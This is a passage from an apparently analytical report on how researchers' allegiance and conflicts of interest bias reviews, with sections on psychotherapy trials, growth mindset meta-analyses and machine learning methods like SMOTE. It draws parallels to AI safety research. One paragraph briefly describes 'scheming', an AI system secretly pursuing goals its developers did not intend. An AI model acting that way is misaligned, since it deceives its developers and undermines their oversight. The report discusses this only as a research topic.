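unfavourable result: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%

A reviewer who is 90% sure that a method works is right to be more suspicious of a study that finds against it than of one that finds for it. But two equally informative studies with opposite results cancel out, so she should still be 90% sure after reading them. If she tells readers that there is one strong study for the method and one weak study against it, they will think the evidence favours the method. She will have counted her belief twice, first to rate the studies and again to reach a conclusion. A reviewer who was only 10% sure that the method works would give the same two studies the opposite ratings.

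### How much room the method of synthesis leaves

A narrative reviewer can decide how much weight to give a study after seeing its result, and readers cannot reproduce her weighting. A loose vote count leaves similar discretion because its rules are unstated. In an analysis with rules stated in advance, the reviewer makes her choices before seeing how they affect the answer, and readers can change a rule and see how much the answer changes. Stating the rules in advance helps less when she already knows the studies, as specialists usually do, because she can foresee which rules will produce the answer she prefers.

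Cooper and Rosenthal (1980), in *Statistical versus traditional procedures for summarizing research findings*, tested how much the method of synthesis affects reviewers' conclusions. They asked 41 graduate students and faculty members to review the same seven studies on whether women persist at tasks longer than men, and randomly assigned each person to write a traditional narrative review or combine the results statistically. As Cook and Leviton report, the statistical reviewers saw more support for the difference. Among the narrative reviewers, 73% concluded that there was probably or definitely no support for it, compared with 32% of the statistical reviewers.

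One likely reason is that people find it hard to add up weak results in their heads, so they miss effects that pooling would detect. Cooper and Rosenthal did not choose participants for their commitment to either conclusion, so their experiment isn't evidence that allegiance distorts narrative reviews. The narrative reviewers were, if anything, too cautious. But the experiment shows that the method of synthesis can change the conclusion even when the studies stay the same, which gives a committed reviewer a reason to prefer one method over another.

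A group of reviewers may be committed too. The statistician Jessica Utts describes a 1988 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that found no scientific justification for belief in parapsychological phenomena. The psychologist who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the parapsychology chapter had already published a similar conclusion, and no parapsychologists helped to write the chapter. Its conclusion may well be correct, but it is not independent confirmation of the chair's earlier one.

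### Two meta-analyses of growth mindset

Statistical reviewers also disagree. A growth mindset is the belief that people can develop their abilities, and many schools use short, cheap programmes to teach it. In 2023 the journal *Psychological Bulletin* published two meta-analyses of these programmes in the same issue, and they came to different conclusions. One was by Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement*, and the other by Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions*. (Both appeared online the year before.)

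| | Macnamara and Burgoyne | Burnette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the programmes raise academic achievement? | For whom, how and why might they work? |
| Evidence | 63 studies with 97,672 students | 53 independent samples from randomised studies, 2002–2020 |
| Outcomes | Academic achievement | Academic results, mental health and social functioning |
| Model | One combined effect per study, with moderators tested one at a time | Multilevel meta-regression, which also models variation within studies |
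| Main academic estimate | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) across all studies | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22) for the students expected to benefit most, when schools ran the programme well |
| Conclusion | Apparent benefits are probably due to poor design, poor reporting and bias | Effects vary widely and can be worthwhile for some groups |

*Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.*

The two main estimates are compatible because they measure different things. If a third of students gained 0.14 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.05. The two teams disagree about whether the larger gain in some groups is real. Macnamara and Burgoyne tested for such differences between groups and found no significant ones that mattered to the theory.

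Macnamara and Burgoyne also gave more weight to study quality. Their overall estimate was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias. In the six studies that best met their standards, they found an effect of 0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10. This result rules out a large average benefit but is compatible with the small one in the full set of studies. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.04, so if the true effect were 0.05, an analysis this precise would have a 23% chance of finding it significant.

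Burnette and colleagues' estimate applies to the groups and conditions in which the theory predicts the largest benefit, so it is weak evidence about the effect of giving the programme to every student. Their 95% prediction interval for academic outcomes ran from −0.08 to 0.35, so a new programme could fail to help even under those conditions.

Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) continued the dispute in the same issue with *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*. They argued that reviewers should study where an intervention's effects are larger or smaller instead of asking whether it works, yes or no. They preferred Burnette and colleagues' methods, and when they applied similar methods to Macnamara and Burgoyne's data, they found a significant benefit for students at risk of doing badly.

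In their reply, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) objected that, besides changing the model, Tipton and colleagues had inconsistently altered effect sizes, the coding of moderators and the set of included studies. They argued that reviewers should make such decisions before the analysis, and that the changes illustrated their original point that apparent benefits may come from flawed methods. They also complained that people in the field embrace papers that support growth mindset and challenge sceptical ones.

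Most of this is a disagreement about method. Two reviewers with no stake in growth mindset could still disagree about whether to combine all of a study's results into one number, or how much to conclude from six good studies. Tipton and colleagues have a strong case against combining results, because doing so for different groups of students can hide a difference between those groups. Macnamara and Burgoyne's case is also strong on the second set of changes, because readers cannot tell whether the data or the model produced the new result if a re-analysis changes both together.

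Both sides also show signs of allegiance. David Yeager, one of Tipton's co-authors, led a large US trial, published in 2019, which found that a growth mindset programme benefited lower-achieving students. Tipton and two other co-authors also worked on that trial. Macnamara and Burgoyne had helped to write a 2018 meta-analysis that found weak effects. Each side therefore defended a position close to its earlier work. Commitment would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if both teams had good reasons for their original views and saw no reason to change them.

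A better test would have people with no position on growth mindset apply each team's rules to the same unaltered data. That would show how much of the gap comes from the rules, though not why each team chose them. Macnamara and Burgoyne also reported that study authors who stood to gain financially from positive findings published larger effects, but this concerns the people who ran the studies rather than the reviewers.

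### Sources of commitment in AI safety

Writers on AI safety have described several reasons why researchers in their field might be committed to particular conclusions. Their arguments rely on examples and interviews, and none measures bias in reviews.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a small community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers at companies and non-profits are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Many also depend on the same funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

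Such ties could discourage a reviewer from criticising a friend's method or a funder's favourite project. But the article reports that academics also tend to date one another, that people generally handle these tensions in good faith, and that close contact helps them share information quickly.

Careers can create a more specific commitment. Someone who has spent years on one research agenda has more to lose if a review finds that it doesn't work. The article's example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers by studying its internal computations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe offered a simpler explanation in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors.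 Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Critics who work on competing approaches may have commitments of their own.

It is hard to predict which way commitment would bias a summary of AI safety research. The article quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. That paper warns that researchers who worry about powerful AI may over-interpret results as signs of dangerous behaviour, and that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find it. A former OpenAI researcher described the opposite pressure to Transformer, saying the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. The essay on motivated reasoning suggests that people might be drawn either to hopeful conclusions or to seeing themselves as willing to face bad news. Its author expects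 bias to matter more where there is less direct evidence, which would make theories about future AI systems more vulnerable than tests of existing ones.

In a review of safety methods, it also matters what the reviewer is committed to. A reviewer whose job depends on a single method has an obvious reason to want it to succeed, but one whose funder supports several competing methods has little reason to favour any one of them.

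## How strongly commitment predicts results, and whether it biases them

Psychotherapy researchers often test treatments that they invented, taught to the therapists and built their careers on. Their trials tend to favour those treatments, but estimates of the strength of this tendency vary widely, and researchers still disagree about whether commitment causes it. Most studies of review authors come from medicine, and they examine financial interests more often than beliefs.

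### How researchers measure allegiance

The review that first raised the issue in psychotherapy was a vote count. Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky (1975), in *Comparative Studies of Psychotherapies*, tallied controlled comparisons and found that most comparisons between therapies showed no significant difference in the share of patients who improved. They called this a "tie score effect". But small studies would produce ties in a count of significant results even if some therapies were better.

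Researchers rarely state their allegiance, so reviewers have to infer it. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024) describes four ways to do this: looking for signs of preference in the paper itself (*reprint analysis*), reading the researcher's earlier papers, interviewing colleagues, and interviewing the researcher. Much recent work uses reprint analysis because it takes the least time.

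Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015), in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, rated researcher allegiance in 1,198 trials on a common scale from 0 to 5, without taking the trials' results into account. They found some sign of allegiance in 793 trials (66%) and none in 142. There was too little information to judge the other 263.

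| Score | What the coders found | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The authors developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 74 (9%) |
| 4 | The authors developed the therapy only | 458 (58%) |
| 3 | An author advocated the therapy, and the authors trained or supervised the therapists | 85 (11%) |
| 2 | The authors only advocated the therapy, or gave it better-trained therapists | 88 (11%) |
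| 1 | The paper explained the therapy more fully than the alternative | 88 (11%) |

Coders often reduce this scale to yes or no, which puts a therapy's inventor in the same category as someone who only described it at greater length. For 388 of the 793 trials, the coders inferred allegiance from a reference to the investigators' own earlier research showing that the therapy worked. This makes the measure partly circular, because people who have studied an effective therapy will have earlier successes to cite.

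Another difficulty is that authors often write their introduction after seeing the results, so a good result may have made the introduction more enthusiastic. Maddox and Berle cite a 1985 check by Berman and colleagues, who compared researchers' current papers with their previous ones and found no significant difference in allegiance.

People who measure allegiance may have commitments too. Bruce Wampold, whose team proposed the scale above, attributes apparent differences between therapies to researcher allegiance. According to a commentary on the mental health research website The Mental Elf, he also promotes his own approach, which emphasises what all therapies have in common.

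### The size of the association

The largest estimate comes from Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*. They reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments and measured the researchers' allegiance in three ways, using the papers, ratings by colleagues who knew the researchers well, and the researchers' own ratings. Each measure predicted which treatment did better, and together they explained 69% of the variance in outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.83.

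Three irrelevant measures would explain about 11% of the variance between 29 studies by chance, so chance accounts for little of that figure. A more serious concern is that people gave their ratings after the studies were finished. A researcher whose therapy had done well might overestimate how committed he had been to it at the start, and his colleagues might too.

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 30 meta-analyses and accounted for studies that appeared in more than one. The mean correlation between allegiance and outcome was 0.262 (P = 0.002), which corresponds to about 7% of the variance. The P value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.10 to 0.41.

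If allegiance and results both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.262 between them would mean that about 58% of studies with above-average allegiance to a therapy had an above-average result for it, compared with 42% of the other studies. With a correlation of 0.83, the figures would be 81% and 19%.

The correlation also varied with whether the meta-analysts themselves believed that commitment biases results. Those who believed this were more likely to find evidence for it, according to *allegiance effects* (2016), a post on a clinical philosophy blog. Their belief may have influenced how they coded the studies, or they may have believed it because they had found good evidence. Munder had already supported the hypothesis in two earlier papers, so the same question applies to his review.

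*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) measured how much larger the effects are when an author has an allegiance. The researchers used 30 Cochrane meta-analyses with 240 trials, which compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care. Within each meta-analysis, they pooled the trials with and without allegiance separately, then divided the first odds ratio by the second. A ratio above 1 means trials with allegiance reported a larger benefit. The average ratio was 1.31, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.66.

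The odds ratio is about 30% higher in trials with allegiance, though Dragioti and colleagues describe this as a 30% inflation of effect sizes. If trials without allegiance found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, trials with allegiance would find that it multiplied the odds by 2.62. The difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, which would double the apparent benefit of a therapy with a true effect of 0.15 but add less than a fifth to that of a therapy with a true effect of 0.8.

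In 18 of the 30 meta-analyses, the trials with allegiance had larger effects, and in the other 12 the trials without it did. A sign test gives a P value of 0.36, so a reviewer who only counted directions would have missed the association. A rough prediction interval, reconstructed from the published figures, runs from about 0.5 to at least 3, so in another set of trials the association could be strong, absent or reversed.

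| Trials with allegiance | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| An author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 (1.15–4.99) |
| An author developed the therapy only | 1.36 (1.07–1.72) |
| Weaker signs of allegiance | 0.64 (0.31–1.30) |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.07 (0.85–1.34) |
| Supportive therapy or counselling | 1.44 (1.01–2.05) |
| Other therapies | 2.35 (1.10–4.99) |

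The association was strongest when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, although only six meta-analyses allowed that comparison. Trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common therapy in the collection, showed little sign of the association. Dragioti and colleagues suggest that researchers in that field have become better at designing trials. An earlier re-analysis by Gaffan and colleagues found a similar change over time in cognitive therapy for depression. According to Maddox and Berle, allegiance predicted half of the variation in outcomes in studies from before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones.

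### Does commitment cause the results?

Researchers may commit to a therapy because it works. Suppose one therapy is better than another by 0.2 standard deviations, 75% of researchers prefer the better one, and every trial is fair. The average trial will still favour its authors' preferred therapy by 0.10 standard deviations (0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2). Correcting for allegiance would then remove a real difference. In *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, Berman and Reich (2010) therefore stress the distinction between a possible confounder and a proven cause.

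Commitment could also distort a trial without any dishonesty. A researcher might choose a weak comparison treatment, give one group of therapists more training, or leave a disappointing result unpublished. Some trials have the same therapists deliver both treatments, so that differences in skill between therapists do not affect the comparison. But Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2012) point out in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* that those therapists may prefer one of the treatments.

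An inventor may also be better than anyone else at delivering or teaching the therapy. A trial would then correctly measure the benefit to its patients, but a health service would be wrong to expect the same benefit from ordinary clinics.

Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, examined whether the association between commitment and results depends on study quality. They used 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and rated features such as randomisation, outcome assessment and whether both treatments were credibly designed. The association was stronger in poor studies than in good ones, whereas if researchers simply preferred the better therapy, it should be at least as clear in the good ones. Differences in how well the treatments were designed explained part of the association, which suggests that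 committed researchers tended to compare a good version of their own therapy with a weaker version of the other.

This is reasonable evidence of bias, but it depends on differences between studies that nobody assigned at random. Dragioti and colleagues found a ratio of 1.54 in high-quality trials and 0.53 in low-quality ones, the reverse of what Munder's result would suggest, though both intervals were wide and included 1. The two teams also rated different aspects of quality, and Munder's team compared therapies with each other while Dragioti's compared them with controls.

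Checks that therapists delivered the treatment as intended seemed to matter more. The ratio was 0.99 (0.62 to 1.56) in trials with such checks and 1.54 (1.01 to 2.35) in trials without them. The difference was only just significant (P = 0.04) in an analysis that tested six characteristics together. It fits the idea that allegiance works partly through how well therapists deliver each treatment, but it does not show whether committed teams improve their own therapy or neglect the alternative.

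Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested the "true efficacy" explanation more directly. They analyzed only 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which they regarded as equally effective. If researchers' allegiance only reflected real differences in efficacy, it should not have predicted the results of these comparisons. But it explained 12% of the variance, and the team concluded that allegiance should be treated as a cause of bias.

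The test is evidence against the view that allegiance only reflects which therapy is better, but it depends on the therapies being equally effective. The results varied little between comparisons, which supports that assumption but also means that allegiance explained 12% of a small amount of variation. Wampold, one of the authors, was already committed to the idea that therapies differ little. The test also does not rule out that committed researchers deliver their preferred therapy better.

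A decisive experiment would assign beliefs to researchers at random, which is hardly possible. The closest of these studies is a 2011 trial by Wilson and colleagues, which Maddox and Berle describe. The trial ran at two sites whose researchers declared different allegiances, and outcomes did not differ between the sites. This is evidence against a large allegiance effect in that trial, but two sites are too few to settle the question for the field.

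### Three later tests

Allegiance could account for the apparent advantage of mindfulness over other psychological treatments. Goldberg and Tucker (2020), in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, re-analysed 60 comparisons between them, involving 5,627 people. Mindfulness did better by 0.13 standard deviations overall, and by more when the researchers had an allegiance to it. Where allegiance was absent or balanced between the treatments, Goldberg and Tucker found no evidence that mindfulness was superior. But the overall advantage is so small that a real difference could easily go undetected in a subset of the studies.

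Maddox and Berle found no such association for cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for PTSD that helps people re-examine their beliefs about the trauma. They scored the treatments in 20 trials on a seven-item scale. A treatment gained points if, for example, the researchers had developed it or its therapists received more training, and lost points if the researchers had removed part of it. Maddox and Berle then subtracted the comparison treatment's score from that of cognitive processing therapy to measure which one the researchers favoured.

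In the 17 trials with an active comparison treatment, each extra point of allegiance to cognitive processing therapy was associated with an increase of 0.07 standard deviations in its advantage (interval −0.05 to 0.19). Maddox and Berle say this supports confidence that the therapy's benefit is genuine, but they caution that a null result does not prove that allegiance has no effect. This caution is important because allegiance favoured the therapy by an average of 0.88 points per trial, so at the upper limit of the interval it would contribute 0.17 of the therapy's overall advantage of 0.25. The best estimate is only 0.06. The coders also scored an item as zero if the paper did not report it, which could hide real differences in training.

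In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) studied humanistic therapy, which relies on an empathic relationship and attention to the client's own experience. A German scientific board had decided that this therapy was not evidence-based. Many of the trials the board considered had used it as the comparison for a treatment the researchers preferred. The team examined 50 of the studies to see whether the researchers' preferences might explain humanistic therapy's poor results.

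| Outcome | Studies | Disadvantage where researchers had an allegiance against humanistic therapy | Disadvantage in other studies | P value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms at end of treatment | 47 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Symptoms at follow-up | 30 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Interpersonal problems | 9 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.002 |
| General functioning | 12 | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Quality of life | 8 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

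*Disadvantage of humanistic therapy in standard deviations, calculated from the published regressions. A negative figure means that it did better than the other therapy.*

The team concluded that there was no clear evidence of an allegiance effect because allegiance was significant for only two of the five outcomes. Counting significant results ignores the direction of the others. Humanistic therapy did relatively better on all five outcomes when the researchers had no clear allegiance against it, so the evidence for an effect is stronger than the count suggests. It is still limited, because some studies measured several outcomes, which means the five results are not independent, and because the team tested so many other characteristics that a few would be significant by chance.

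The researchers' allegiance was also significantly related to whether a treatment was *bona fide* (P = 0.01), meaning a genuine version of the therapy by criteria such as the use of an established manual and trained therapists. Only about half of the humanistic treatments were bona fide. Analysts cannot easily separate allegiance from treatment quality by statistical adjustment, and they should not try to if researchers use poor versions of therapies they do not believe in, because that is one of the ways allegiance would cause bias.

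### When the reviewers have a stake

In their study of disclosure, Dragioti and colleagues found signs of reviewer allegiance in 56 of 146 psychotherapy meta-analyses. In 50 of those 56, at least one reviewer was also an author of an included trial and had an allegiance to the therapy in that trial. These counts show how common such allegiance is, but not how much it changes the reviews.

Lieb, von der Osten-Sacken and colleagues (2016), in *Conflicts of interest and spin in reviews of psychological therapies*, examined 95 systematic reviews from 2010 to 2013 on therapies for anxiety, depression and personality disorders. They recorded whether the reviewers declared conflicts of interest or included their own trials, and whether each review's conclusions failed to match its results (*spin*). The Psychologist's report on the research says that financial conflicts are less of a risk in this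 field, but that researchers may be particularly vulnerable to non-financial ones.

Lieb and colleagues counted reviewers as having an allegiance if they reached favourable conclusions about treatments they had studied themselves. This definition can show how often reviewers favour treatments they have studied, but not whether a stake in a treatment leads to favourable conclusions. A reviewer who had studied a therapy for 20 years and concluded that it failed would not count as having an allegiance.

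The best-known medical example is *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998), which examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference. Companies may have sought out people who already doubted the harm, so the comparison does not show that money changed anyone's mind. Either way, the affiliation was very informative for a reader deciding how far to trust a review.

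Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues (2016) found a similar contrast among 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants. Of the 54 with an employee of the drug's manufacturer as an author, one (2%) included a negative statement about the drug in the conclusion of its abstract, compared with 57 of the other 131 (44%).

Both studies measured conclusions, which can differ between reviewers who have the same results. If a drug reduces symptoms slightly and causes nausea, one reviewer might call it "effective and generally well tolerated" and another "of small benefit, with side effects". A Cochrane methodology review by Hansen and colleagues (2019), *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, considered results and conclusions separately. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions (ratio 1.98, interval 1.26 to 3.11). It remained uncertain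 whether their numerical results were more favourable.

Readers of a meta-analysis can therefore partly protect themselves by looking at the pooled effect before the conclusion, though they should still check which studies the reviewer left out. A narrative review doesn't offer this protection because it has no pooled effect.

Financial interest and belief in a treatment are hard to separate in psychotherapy research, because the same person may have invented the treatment, believe in it and earn money from teaching it. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* lists training courses, books, manuals and speaking fees among the ways researchers can profit from a therapy they test.

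Journals have asked about money for longer than about allegiance, and authors are more used to declaring it. Of the 793 trials in which Dragioti and colleagues found allegiance, 71% named their source of funding, but only 25 (3%) mentioned allegiance, and one adjusted for it. Of the 146 meta-analyses, 25 reported allegiance and six assessed its effect, whereas 107 included a declaration about other interests. A statement that authors have no financial conflicts is therefore little evidence of whether they are testing or reviewing their own ideas.

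### What carries over to AI safety

These correlations and ratios come from particular therapies, drugs and industries, so none of them is an estimate for AI safety. Even within psychotherapy, they range from explaining none of the variance to explaining most of it. It is more useful to ask whether the conditions that might produce bias also exist in AI research.

Inventors of safety methods often run the first tests of them, and they choose the baseline and decide how much effort to put into making it work. A rival method implemented with little effort is like a therapy delivered without a manual or trained therapists. AI researchers can also leave unfavourable results unpublished, and reviewers may include their own experiments. Because most summaries of safety methods are narrative, the medical evidence on conclusions is more relevant to them than the evidence on pooled results.

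AI safety experiments differ from therapy trials in two ways that should reduce some kinds of bias. A therapist's enthusiasm can influence both the treatment and the patient, but a model's weights are the same whoever runs the test. Other teams can also repeat an experiment exactly if the inventors release the model, code and prompts, whereas nobody can repeat a course of therapy with the same patients. These differences matter less when people take part, as in the experiments on AI debate, where researchers write the instructions and train the participants.

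Automation also gives AI researchers more chances to get a result they favor than psychotherapy researchers have. A clinical trial may take years, so there are few chances to try again. An AI team can test 50 settings in a week and report the best, and its commitment may influence when it stops testing. *Allegiance Effects in Assessment* (Lilienfeld and Jones, 2008) discusses research by Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini which suggests that allegiance effects may extend to actuarial risk assessment, in which a formula predicts, for example, whether an offender will commit another crime. Lilienfeld and Jones add that the mechanism is still unclear. The scoring rules in these assessments are largely fixed, as they are in many AI benchmarks, so automatic scoring may not remove the problem.

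AI researchers could measure the association in their own field by adapting Dragioti and colleagues' design. For each safety method, they would pool the inventors' results separately from outsiders' results, then compare the two using the same outcome and baseline. They would need many methods that both groups had tested in similar ways. The two studies of SafeChain, the safety training data discussed earlier, differ in too many ways to allow even one clean comparison.

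## Authors who test their own methods

Most machine-learning papers propose a new method and test it against older ones, so their authors start with an allegiance to the new method. Company ties are easier to count than this allegiance. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on natural language processing had at least one author from industry.

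The most detailed evidence on authors who test their own methods comes from machine learning research outside AI safety. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed the research that followed SMOTE, a technique for unbalanced data, in which one class is much rarer than another. For example, a developer training software to recognise dangerous chatbot requests might have 100 dangerous examples and 10,000 harmless ones. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class by taking two similar real ones and placing a new one at a random point on the line between them.

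Researchers have proposed many variants and alternatives since 2002. The review covers 71 studies with experiments, and 69 of them propose a method. In 68 of these, the authors reported that their own method was the best overall, though in 41 they also stated an exception.

### How a paper can favour its own method

Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, describe several ways authors can overstate the value of a new method, often unintentionally. One is to look for datasets on which it does well. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one and has an even chance of beating it on any dataset. Authors who try 20 datasets have a 59% chance of finding at least ten wins, and could then publish a score of ten out of ten by reporting only ten of those wins.

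Datasets can also overlap. Two of the 20 datasets used to test one SMOTE variant were a collection of satellite data and that collection's own training file. Intharah and colleagues checked whether new methods beat SMOTE more often on data that the methods' authors had modified or generated. The new methods won slightly less often on such data (75.3% of decided comparisons) than on original data (80.1%).

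Authors also choose the baselines. Two simple remedies for unbalanced data are to give mistakes on the rare class more weight during training and to lower the score at which the software raises an alarm. Only one of the 71 studies used plain class weighting as a baseline, and three used a lower threshold. The share of studies with a baseline that did nothing about the imbalance fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. Without such baselines, a reader cannot tell whether a complicated method achieves anything that a simple adjustment would not.

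Tuning effort is harder for readers to see. In 35 of the 71 studies, the authors chose the settings of their own method, or the amount of rebalancing, using results from the final evaluation data. One team chose among 294 configurations of its own method but only two of plain SMOTE. If every configuration were equally good and each score had an independent random error of one percentage point, the best of 294 would beat the best of two by about 2.3 points on average. Configurations tested on the same data share some of their errors, so the real advantage would be smaller, but the method with more configurations would still have one.

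Effort can also differ in less deliberate ways. Boulesteix and Eugster suggest that authors tend to accept a poor result from a competitor's software, but would search stubbornly for a programming error if their own method did badly.

The choice of metric alone can change which method scores best. For example, a filter might screen 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous. At a strict setting, it catches 50 dangerous requests and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones. At a looser setting, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 990. Many papers on unbalanced data report the *G-mean*, which is the square root of the share of dangerous requests caught multiplied by the share of harmless ones let through. The looser setting raises the G-mean from 0.70 to 0.90, but it lowers *F1*, which combines the share of dangerous requests caught with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.40 to 0.15.

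SMOTE has much the same effect as loosening the setting. Intharah and colleagues compared it with no rebalancing in 636 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm.

| Metric | What it rewards | Pairings in which SMOTE won |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Accuracy on both classes at the chosen threshold | 83.5% |
| F1 | Catching rare cases with few false alarms | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | Ranking rare cases above common ones, whatever the threshold | 49.7% |
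| PR-AUC | The same, with more emphasis on avoiding false alarms | 34.3% |

SMOTE would look like a clear success in a paper that reported only the G-mean, but harmful in one that reported only PR-AUC. Authors in this field report the G-mean more often than any other metric, in 41 of the 71 studies.

### Counting the wins

A typical results table has a row for each dataset and a column for each method, with the best score in bold. A reader who counts the bold figures is counting votes by direction, on datasets the authors chose. Only 24 of the 71 studies give standard deviations, so the reader often cannot tell how uncertain a win is.

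Janez Demšar's 2006 guide to comparing classifiers did much to spread significance tests in machine learning. He advised against counting only the wins that are significant on a single dataset, because the cutoff for significance is arbitrary. A sign test on all the wins and losses is legitimate, but he preferred the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which has more power because it also ranks the differences by size.

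Better statistical tests don't correct for choices authors make before running them. Of the 71 studies, 52 used a significance test, but such a test is biased if the authors run it on the same data they used to choose their settings. In 19 studies, the authors compared their method with competitors one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a false success more likely.

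Intharah and colleagues combined the results from 29 papers that reported scores for both plain SMOTE and their authors' own new method. The new methods won 1,102 comparisons, lost 293 and tied 100, which is a win rate of 79.0% excluding ties. The 95% interval, from 73.3% to 84.5%, accounts for the fact that results from the same paper are related. Authors did report some losses, with at least one in 24 of the 29 papers. The win rate also varied by metric, from 83% on ROC-AUC to 57% (62 of 109) on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

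These figures show what authors publish, but they are a poor guide to choosing a method. Each comparison comes from a paper with its own datasets, learning algorithms and metrics, and 68 methods cannot all be the best. According to the review, a method that leads in one study always ranks below the new proposal in any later study that includes it. Counting first places would therefore mostly measure how many papers each method's own authors had written.

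Readers also learn little from a claim of first place when almost every author makes one. Suppose half of the 69 methods were the best available when their authors published them, and all of those authors said so. Then about 97% of the other authors made the same claim. Reading that a method came first would raise the probability that it was the best from 50% to 51%.

An independent benchmark of 85 methods on 104 datasets (Kovács, 2019) found little sign of the accumulated gains we would expect if steady progress explained why each new method beats the last. The ten best-ranked methods had average ROC-AUCs between 0.901 and 0.904, and the best variant for each learning algorithm beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009. SMOTE was better on average than doing nothing, but the benchmark included neither the strongest learning algorithms nor the two simple remedies.

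Only one of the 69 author teams reported no advantage over simple baselines, and it was also the only team that had registered its plan in advance. We would expect this if registration made authors more candid, but one paper is far too little evidence to show that it does.

The review also has weaknesses. Its authors selected the papers by judgement, favouring influential ones. AI models did most of the coding under written rules, with checks by other models and the authors. A random sample from a wider search suggests that the selected papers are more thorough than most in some respects, such as significance testing, but their authors were more likely to choose settings by looking at test scores. Intharah and colleagues also argue that a new SMOTE variant should no longer count as a contribution in itself, which gives them a position to defend. This matters more for their judgements about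 the field than for the count of 68 out of 69, which others can check against the papers.

### Win rates in feature selection

A similar pattern appears in research on *feature selection*, the choice of which input variables a model should use. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 papers published between 1994 and 2025. They call their work a meta-analysis, but they counted wins rather than pooling effect sizes. They calculated the share of datasets on which each paper's new method beat every baseline. This share averaged 78% across the 25 papers that allowed the calculation. When a paper gave several sets of results, they used the one most favourable to the new method, so 78% is a best-case figure for the new methods.

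Papers with fewer datasets reported higher win rates. Among the 12 papers with six datasets or fewer, the average was 87%, and eight reported a win on every dataset. Among the 12 with eight datasets or more, it was 67%, and only one reported a clean sweep. (The remaining paper's entry lacks a number of datasets.)

Selective choice of datasets could produce this difference, but so could other factors. Papers with more datasets often had more baselines, and a method has to beat every baseline to score a win. If a new method and the baselines are all equally good, it has a 50% chance of beating one baseline but only a 12.5% chance of beating seven. Ebiele and colleagues also point out that improving on existing methods gets harder as a field matures, and the later papers used more datasets. The numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explained 33% of the variation in win rates.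 With so few papers, three unrelated measures would explain about 12% by chance.

They conclude that most new methods cannot beat a model that uses all the available variables, which is more than their data support. In the six papers that reported this comparison, the new methods won on 73.6% of datasets on average. The firmer finding is that the other 22 papers omitted the comparison, although it is the obvious way to find out whether selecting features helped at all.

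### Neutral comparisons and exchanged designs

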